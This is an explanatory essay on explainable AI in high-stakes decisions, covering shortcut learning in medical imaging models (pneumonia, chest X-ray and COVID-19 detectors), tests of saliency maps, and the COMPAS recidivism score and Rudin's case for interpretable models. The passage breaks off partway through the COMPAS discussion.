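# Explainable AI and the Use of Deep Learning in High-Stakes Decisions

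## The question and the three groups that explanations are meant to serve

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to show people how artificial intelligence systems arrive at their outputs. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its formal start to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on the subject. The need came from machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It came above all from deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. Such systems now read medical scans, score loan applicants, rank job candidates and drive taxis, and nobody can fully say why they give a particular output.

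Many regulators and international bodies conclude that AI systems should be explainable when they make or inform serious decisions. They base this on claims about what explanations do for people, which researchers can check against real cases. The same cases are also relevant to whether deep learning is safe enough for such decisions at all.

### What counts as a high-stakes decision

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income or safety. UK data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, has a similar concept. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, defines a decision as "significant" if it has a legal effect on a person or a similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a visa or housing support has a legal effect. Turning down an online credit application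 has a similarly significant effect, and freezing a bank account on suspicion of fraud can too. The ICO's example of a decision that is not significant is a video service's recommendation of what to watch next, which the system makes alone but which has little effect on the viewer.

The special legal rules apply only where no human has a meaningful part in the decision. To have a meaningful part, a person must review the case before the decision takes effect and have the training and authority to change it. Occasional spot checks do not qualify. The rules therefore do not normally cover a doctor who weighs an AI reading before making a diagnosis. The doctor's decision is still high-stakes, because bad advice can do harm even when a person approves it.

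### How a neural network reaches an output

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input enters as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. The units of the next layer do the same with those results, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for the likelihood of pneumonia. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a large set of past examples and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

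Even in a tiny network, "how much does income matter?" may have no single answer, because the effect of income can depend on the applicant's current income and debt. Suppose a lender's network has two inputs, income and debt, both in tens of thousands of pounds. Unit A computes income minus debt, unit B computes debt minus 2, and each gives zero if its result is negative. The final score is A minus three times B. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1 scores 3, and a little more debt lowers her score by one point per £10,000. Once her debt passes 2, unit B becomes positive and each further £10,000 lowers her score by four points. If her debt exceeds her income, unit A gives zero, and a small pay rise no longer changes her score.

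A person can trace that network by hand, but a real one is too large. If every pixel of a 224-by-224 X-ray fed into a first layer of 1,000 units, that layer alone would have about 50 million weights, and each later layer would mix the results again. Practical image networks are designed to need fewer weights, but they still commonly have millions. Someone with the full list of weights can reproduce any output exactly and still not know why the network gave it. A doctor wants to know whether the score came from fluid in the lung or from something irrelevant in the picture, and no weight is labelled "fluid". *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), attributes the problem to the same features: many layers, very many parameters, and effects that do not simply add up. The post, which gives its contributors'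 views and not the organisation's, adds that even experts often cannot understand the inner workings.

### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque when people cannot explain its outputs, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes deliberate corporate or state secrecy from the opacity that comes with machine learning itself. It also counts technical illiteracy as a third form of opacity, since most people cannot read code, although an expert can read it for them.

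Complexity and secrecy need different remedies. A court or a legislature can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, but publishing the weights of a deep network doesn't make it understandable, since its engineers already have the weights and still can't fully explain its decisions. A secret formula with six factors needs no explanation method, because people can understand it once the owner is made to reveal it.

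Secrecy can also make a complex network harder to explain. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying a network from the inside require its weights and internal signals, which the owners of many of the most powerful models keep private. Official guidance mostly allows this secrecy. Under the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency does not generally extend to source code or datasets, partly because these may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. The ICO's *Benefits and risks*, guidance now under review, allows an organisation to withhold details such as the weight of each factor if it records a justification. It also accepts a stronger case for withholding reasons in fraud detection, where people could use them to avoid being caught.

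### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

*Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing from the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, describes two broad routes to an explanation. A developer can restrict the model's design so that people can follow how it works, or leave the model opaque and apply one of several kinds of explanation method afterwards.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
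|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough in form that a person can follow how it reaches each output | A lender refuses anyone who missed more than two payments in the past year. |
| Post-hoc explanation | An account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards | A lender fits a short list of rules to its neural network's past decisions and shows an applicant the rule that matches her refusal. |
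| Feature attribution | A post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output | Missed payments account for 60% of a refusal, existing debt for 30% and a short time in the job for 10%. |
| Saliency map | A feature attribution for images, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered | A coloured patch over the lower left lung marks the area behind a pneumonia score. |
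| Counterfactual explanation | A statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change | With £3,000 more in annual income, the applicant would have got the loan. |

Explanation methods give different kinds of information. The Royal Society notes that a saliency map can show an expert which part of the data mattered but gives little insight into how the model used it. Attribution methods assign a number to each input. SHAP, for example, does this using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Counterfactuals describe little of the model, but they show what would have to change to get a different result, which is often the practical question.

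Some systems fall between the two routes. The Royal Society describes one that DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London built from more than 14,000 retinal scans. One neural network turns a scan into a map of features such as haemorrhages, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis with a confidence percentage. Doctors can inspect the map to see which signs of disease the second network was given. This is more useful than a diagnosis alone, but both networks are deep, and the map does not show why the first one labelled a given patch as a haemorrhage.

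A faithful explanation matches what the model computed. Post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, because the second method that produces them can reproduce the model's outputs while using different features of the data. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a simple substitute matched an opaque model completely, people could use the substitute to understand the model, and the model would not be opaque. They conclude that any post-hoc explanation of a model that is still opaque must be unfaithful, or else nobody knows whether it is faithful.

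The argument is strongest against substitutes meant to represent the whole model, and weaker against narrower statements. For example, anyone with access to the lender's system can check the counterfactual in the table by raising the income figure and running the model again. If the loan is then approved, the statement is true of the model, even if it reveals little about the rest of the model's behavior.

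Several of the best-documented disputes about opaque decisions concern models much simpler than deep networks, including scores that predict reoffending, credit scores and a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam. These disputes are still relevant to deep learning. Many post-hoc methods work by varying the inputs and watching the output, so they run the same way on a short formula as on a deep network. With the short formula, researchers can also check the explanation against the formula itself. If a method misleads people there, they have little reason to trust it on a network with a billion weights, although success on a simple model does not guarantee success on a deep one. What a regulator or an applicant can do with an explanation also often depends less on the type of model than on what the institution does next.

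### The policy argument as three claims

Policy documents give a long list of reasons for wanting explanations, from legal compliance to human dignity. Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, links explainability to trust, reliability and the protection of human rights. Much of the list comes down to three claims about developers, regulators and users.

The first claim, about reliability, is that developers need explanations to find faults. The Royal Society gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers need to know why a system malfunctioned even if the error was minor. If the claim is right, a team with explanations should catch faults that ordinary testing misses, or catch them sooner. Orgad and colleagues cite researchers who traced a model's behaviour back to individual training examples, found mislabelled ones and improved its accuracy. A robotics team used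 the same technique to discard harmful demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results from 33% of the original data. But Orgad and colleagues also report a widespread view that such research has had little practical effect. They cite a benchmark on which plain instructions and further training often steered language models better than methods based on the models' internals. Afroogh and colleagues reject post-hoc explanation as a way of earning users' trust, but accept that developers have found it useful for debugging.

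The second claim is that regulators need explanations to detect discrimination. The Royal Society holds that checking a system for bias takes some transparency, and gives the example of a risk score from which the developer has removed ethnicity. Postcodes can carry much of the same information, and an outsider who cannot see how the score uses them will struggle to judge the effect. The ICO adds that giving reasons to the people affected can expose unfair outcomes that are otherwise hard to spot. However, a regulator can also compare refusal rates or error rates between groups without looking inside the model. The claim therefore needs evidence that explanations reveal something this comparison does not, and that they do not mislead. Afroogh and colleagues cite work in which explanations made a model appear to depend on race when it depended on age, because the two were correlated in the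 data. They also cite work in which explanations failed to reveal the bias behind clearly biased decisions.

The third claim is that users need explanations to decide well or to challenge a decision. "Users" here means both the people who decide with the system's help, such as doctors or loan officers, and the people whom the decision concerns, such as patients or applicants, who may never see the system. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, treats these two groups and auditors as three separate audiences.

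For the doctor, the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The test is whether doctors make better decisions with the advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. Even people who favour explanations have doubts about whether they achieve this. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, held a workshop in March 2025 with clinicians, developers and officials. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* is the MHRA's record of the discussion, not formal policy. Participants warned that too little detail can lead to blind trust, that too much can overload people and lower their confidence, and that clinicians may come to doubt their own judgement when they override a machine.

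The ICO guidance names two purposes that reasons can serve for the applicant. They can help her challenge the decision, or help her change her behaviour to get a better result in future. The first depends on contestability, the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it overturned. The second is called recourse. An explanation can provide one without the other. "You needed £3,000 more income" gives the applicant a target, but if the lender recorded her income wrongly, she needs to see the figure it used and know how to reach someone who can correct it.

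The official texts set firm goals for explanation but qualify the means of reaching them. The OECD principle calls for plain information on the factors or logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". It does not attach that condition to information that lets people challenge an output that harms them, though a general proviso about context and the state of the art covers both. The ICO and Turing guidance grew out of a 2018 government commitment, and the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes the guidance as good practice, not a statutory code.

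### Two standards for deployment

The hard case is a system that performs well in tests but that nobody can explain. Under one standard, it is enough to have good outcome evidence, which means the measured results of using the system, such as trial results or crash rates. The other standard also requires an account of the reasons behind individual decisions.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee took a strict version of the second position. According to *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the committee held that nobody should deploy a system that substantially affects people's lives unless it can fully explain its decisions, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The government replied that overemphasizing transparency could deter the development of deep learning, and that in healthcare any such rule had to be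 weighed against the likely benefits.

Afroogh and colleagues defend a version of the first standard. They compare AI systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have given safely for decades based on clinical testing, although scientists still do not completely understand how it works. They propose that qualified experts verify and certify what AI systems do, while research into how the systems work continues separately. Philosophers dispute how far the analogy with medicines holds, and this dispute matters most for cancer screening.

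The drawbacks of the choice depend on whether explanation reduces accuracy. The OECD principle's rationale warns that it may, because a model that people can understand has to use fewer variables. Earlier MHRA work, summarised in the workshop report, calls the trade-off a myth. The Royal Society's position is more specific and probably nearer the truth. It holds that interpretable and opaque models perform about equally well on some structured problems, while other problems need methods that nobody can readily follow. Where performance is similar, the stricter standard sacrifices little accuracy, and an organisation that still prefers an opaque model should have to say why.

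Members of the public value explanations more for some decisions than for others. In 2018 the ICO and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester asked citizens' juries to choose between accuracy and explanation in four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching kidney donors with recipients, shortlisting job applicants and selecting offenders for rehabilitation. The Royal Society reports that jurors put accuracy first in healthcare and valued explanation highly in criminal justice. They cared more about reasons where someone might need them to contest a decision or to do better next time. This fits a limit of outcome evidence, which describes how a system performs on average. If a lender is right about 95% of applicants, a refused applicant cannot tell from that figure whether she is in the other 5%.

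Defenders of the outcomes standard can answer that people often cannot explain their own decisions either. The Royal Society replies that important human decisions come with second opinions, audits and appeals, which partly substitute for an explanation. That reply supports building the same safeguards around AI at least as much as it supports explaining the model. The Royal Society also argues that understanding how a system works matters most when someone moves it to a new setting, where its past results may no longer hold, and this argument is harder for defenders of the outcomes standard to answer.

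## Hospital models that learned the wrong pattern

Two medical cases test the claim that developers need explanations to find faults. A model for predicting pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than other patients, and networks for reading chest X-rays relied partly on signs of where the image was taken. Both had learned shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data for the wrong reason and fail elsewhere. Researchers found the asthma fault by reading a model, but found the X-ray faults mainly by testing networks on images from other hospitals.

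### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and also safer for them.

Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is a common measure of accuracy, defined here as the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

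Another method in the project produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthma patients in the records died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked well. The model had learned to predict who would die after receiving the usual care, but the project's aim was to identify who would be in danger without it. If a hospital had used the model to send asthma patients home, they would have lost the care that had kept their death rate low.

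Ordinary testing would not have exposed this fault. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them low-risk would have scored well. Testing at another hospital would not have exposed it either if doctors there treated asthma patients the same way.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned from the same records that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to fix this, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

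The episode is good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous fault that does not show up in accuracy figures. It is weaker evidence about the network itself, since nobody showed what the network had learned. It also suggests that developers could fit a readable model just to find problems in the data, fix them, and then deploy a more accurate model, though the project did not do this. But as the researchers pointed out, the network may have learned harmful patterns that the readable model did not.

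### An additive model that experts could edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and recorded 46 facts about each. They fitted a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. This kind of model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the values from all the curves:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + ... + f(age, cancer) + ...

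The two-input terms cover cases where one input's effect depends on the other. Cancer, for instance, raised the risk most in the youngest adults. The algorithm fits the one-input curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much each would improve the model. The pneumonia model kept ten pairs, for 56 terms in all.

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. The baseline of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if everything else is average. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more, which raises it to at least about 30%. A doctor can check whether the graph for each term makes medical sense.

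The asthma graph again showed asthma lowering the risk. An expert could set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, and leave every other term alone. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because hospitals had entered zero for any normal or unmeasured rate.

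The readable model was also accurate. The table gives the AUC of each method on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, one-input curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
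| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The 1990s neural network is not in the table, but it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so it was about as accurate as the GA2M. Readability therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on these two tasks. Caruana and colleagues do not report a GA2M result for the other pneumonia dataset, where the opaque network had a larger lead over logistic regression, 0.09.

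An editable model still depends on the expert who reads it. Doctors spotted the asthma term because they knew that asthma was dangerous, but they could have missed a false pattern that looked medically plausible. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes, and that some would change if developers added or removed inputs and retrained the model. Deleting the asthma term may also fail to remove the whole problem, since wheezing is another of the 46 inputs. Large models are also hard to check in full. The model for returns to hospital had more than 4,000 terms, and the paper explains its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

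In a later talk, Caruana (2017) made a very strong version of the developers' claim, arguing that even a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. This demand is realistic when the inputs are facts such as age and asthma, but much harder to meet for an X-ray. The brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor would learn nothing from a curve for each pixel.

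### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that detect pneumonia at one hospital also work at others. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a standard image network, with about seven million learned parameters, on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. Every test used images from patients who were not in the training data.

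| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital networks in Indiana, where the estimates were imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases.

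The figure of 0.931 is misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training images. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia by the study's labels, compared with about 1% of those from NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the labelling there also counted possible cases more liberally. A model that scored patients only by hospital, with Mount Sinai higher, would have an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. Within each hospital, the network trained on both scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on one.

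Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. A heatmap of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the tokens were not essential, since most regions of a typical NIH image were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network identified without error whether a Mount Sinai image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

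These results show that the shortcut was available, and a further experiment showed that pneumonia networks use it. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, which made the shortcut stronger, the score rose to 0.899 at the original two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

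### COVID-19 detectors that recognized the source of the image

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) rebuilt such networks to find out what they had learned.

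The problem began with the training data. Like several of the earlier groups, DeGrave and colleagues took their COVID-19 images from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and their images of healthy or otherwise ill patients from the NIH collection. As a result, every difference between the two collections, including the style of lettering, perfectly separated the COVID-19 patients from the others. They also built a second dataset, which they expected to have fewer such differences, from hospitals in a single region of Spain.

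Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from that dataset. On images from the other dataset, DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of only 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better at new hospitals. The gap remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have come from a difference in what the labels meant.

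The researchers then used saliency maps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test whether the markers affected the network's output, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The swap raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had such a large effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the estimate, because patients in the COVID-19 images tended to sit higher in the frame.

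This is the best X-ray evidence for the developers' claim, because the researchers drew specific, testable suspicions from the maps. But poor results at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong, and the researchers needed the edited images to prove what it was. They also needed a large sample. Co-author Joseph Janizek noted in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems become clear only across many. Fortunately, the researchers thought that clinical use of these networks was rare or nonexistent.

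### Whether a saliency map reflects the network

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorize the labels. In both tests, a map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

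The simplest map in the study uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses signals from the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same after the researchers randomized every layer. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without a trained network. Someone using such a map to look for faults would mostly see the outlines in the X-ray.

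Some methods, such as integrated gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the image changes step by step from a blank one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, but a person looking at the picture could easily miss this. DeGrave and colleagues used an extension of integrated gradients for their COVID-19 maps, which is another reason their marker-swapping experiment matters.

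*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later argued that the choice of task can distort these tests, and described modified tasks on which guided backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. A method that fails on one task may therefore still work on others. Passing a test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the network's weights change and still give a poor account of what the network computed.

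### Faults that nobody suspects yet

A developer who inspects a new network usually does not know which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in this situation by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to one category of images, and confirmed that the trained networks relied on it. They also trained normal networks that did not rely on these shortcuts.

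Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and chose images that contained it, but gave no clear sign of the problem when they looked only at images without it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The maps also often highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, which could lead a developer to waste time on a shortcut that wasn't there.

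The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. The median rating for a faulty network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Telling participants about possible shortcuts beforehand lowered the median to 2, but only with a method that measures how much an output depends on a concept the user has named. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they have no special reason to suspect a scanner's colour settings.

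*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective. A score can show that an explanation contains traces of a fault, but a developer still has to notice them. The evidence so far is much stronger for using explanations to investigate a suspected fault than for relying on them to reveal one that nobody suspected.

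### What testing at new hospitals can miss

Testing a model at a new hospital has a large advantage over explanation because nobody needs to guess the shortcut in advance. It revealed the failures of both the pneumonia and the COVID-19 networks, and it does not require access to the weights. However, it reveals little about the cause of a failure. Orgad and colleagues argue that standard evaluations can detect failures but cannot show where they come from or how to fix them in a principled way.

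A more serious problem is that the same shortcut may also work at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a tube to drain the trapped air. A network can learn to recognize the drain instead of the collapse. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, the network could score well at all of them and still miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most. In the asthma case, too, treatment affected the data, and the model used that effect as if it were information about the illness. DeGrave and colleagues raise a similar concern about a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray, which networks can also recognize at new hospitals. They conclude that testing on outside data is not enough and that explanation should be required for clinical use.

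Outside testing does have limits, but explanation is not the only remedy. Once someone suspects that a network relies on chest drains, they can score it separately on patients with and without them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained on the NIH images had an AUC of 0.940 on patients with drains and 0.770 on those without. The essential step was a medical insight about how treatment appears in the images, which could come from a saliency map, from looking through them or from a doctor's experience.

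### Shortcuts in current medical models

The networks in these studies are now old, but newer and larger ones have similar faults. Many are foundation models, which developers train on very large datasets and then apply to many tasks. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+, and two conventional networks. Their tool adds one disease to a real X-ray and is designed to leave the rest of the image unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic.

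Adding one disease to an image also raised all four models' scores for other diseases. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition tested. The models seem to have partly learned that sick people tend to have several conditions at once. Some of the effect may come from the tool used to add the diseases. For most other conditions the researchers tried to add, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35–50% of the images, and a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images would be correct.

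The edited images also helped to fix the problem. When Cooke and colleagues trained a network on both real and edited X-rays, its AUC improved by 3–19% on images from the two collections used to build the network and the editing tool, and by 1–11% on outside collections for five of the six conditions. But the training introduced a smaller fault. Because each edited image had only one added disease, the network reported two diseases together too rarely.

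Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and written medical reports. They attached 17 simple classifiers at successive depths of its image network to see where its confidence in a diagnosis arose. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose sharply in the late layers and was higher for healthy patients with a chest drain than for those without one. Earlier experiments with artificial marks had found that small, local shortcuts appear at that depth. The evidence that MedCLIP used drains as a shortcut is suggestive but not conclusive, because the AUC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). A clearer problem was that the model's predicted probabilities did not match how often patients had the disease.

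Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks that each look for one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If that property alone separates patients with COVID-19 from the others, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) offers free tools that check large X-ray collections and flag images for people to review.

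All these checks depend on accurate records. The NIH collection has no complete record of which patients had drains, so Pedersen and colleagues used labels produced by another network for patients without a collapsed lung. They looked at five of the images themselves and found drains in three that the network had labelled as having none. In the Spanish collection, they found an X-ray of a skull with labels for lung disease.

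## Recidivism and credit scores: whether an opaque model is needed

On the pneumonia data, a model that doctors could read and edit was about as accurate as the opaque ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is typical. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of opaque models with explanations attached.

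Her main example is COMPAS, a score that US courts and parole boards use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. Experts designed COMPAS without deep learning, and its documentation describes little more than a weighted sum, so it is opaque only because its owner keeps the details secret. COMPAS is therefore good evidence about secrecy, data errors and fairness, but weaker evidence about whether anyone needs deep networks.

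### How COMPAS works

COMPAS dates from the 1990s and belongs to Equivant, formerly Northpointe. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The assessment has 137 questions. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS gives one score for the risk of any new crime and another for the risk of violent crime. Each score runs from 1 to 10, where 1–4 means low risk, 5–7 medium and 8–10 high.

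The vendor has published the general form of the violence score but not the weights, which appear here as w₁ to w₅. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce it:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The last three terms are sub-scores that each combine several answers. If Equivant published the weights and the rules for the sub-scores, anyone could work out a score by hand.

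### Rudin's argument

Like Afroogh and colleagues, Rudin starts from the premise that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model cannot be fully faithful. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether her case is one of those. Even an explanation that predicts every output may rely on different inputs than the model does.

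Rudin's second point is that opacity hides errors. A complicated form gives people more chances to enter something incorrectly, and a secret formula stops them from checking the result. Adding an explanation means checking two models instead of one. Opacity also makes it hard to combine a score with other information. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so a Florida man with no record who was charged with kidnapping received the lowest score. A judge has to consider the charge separately without knowing how much it should count, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves it out.

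The third step of the argument is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a graph in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the graph has no data behind it. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

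Rudin also gives a reason why accurate simple models should be common. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. This is a hypothesis about typical datasets and may not hold for a particular one.

She proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker one would require any organization that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

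The first two steps show that opacity has drawbacks, but not that these outweigh a large gain in accuracy, so the case for a ban depends mostly on the third step.

### Two reconstructions of the same secret formula

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It included a statistical model, in effect a post-hoc explanation of COMPAS, that predicted people's scores from their race, age, sex and criminal history. Race still predicted the scores after the model adjusted for the other factors, and ProPublica took this as evidence of racial bias.

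Rudin and colleagues object that ProPublica's model treated age too simply by assuming its effect was linear. ProPublica's code actually sorted people into three age bands, which is also a crude simplification. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way, and Black defendants are younger on average, a model that handles age badly can attribute to race some of the effect of age.

To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues looked at people with no known criminal history before the current arrest, whose scores should depend on little except age. The lowest scores at each age formed a curve rather than a straight line, so the effect of an extra year varied with age. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 points up to age 33, 0.032 points from 33 to 50, and 0.021 points after that.

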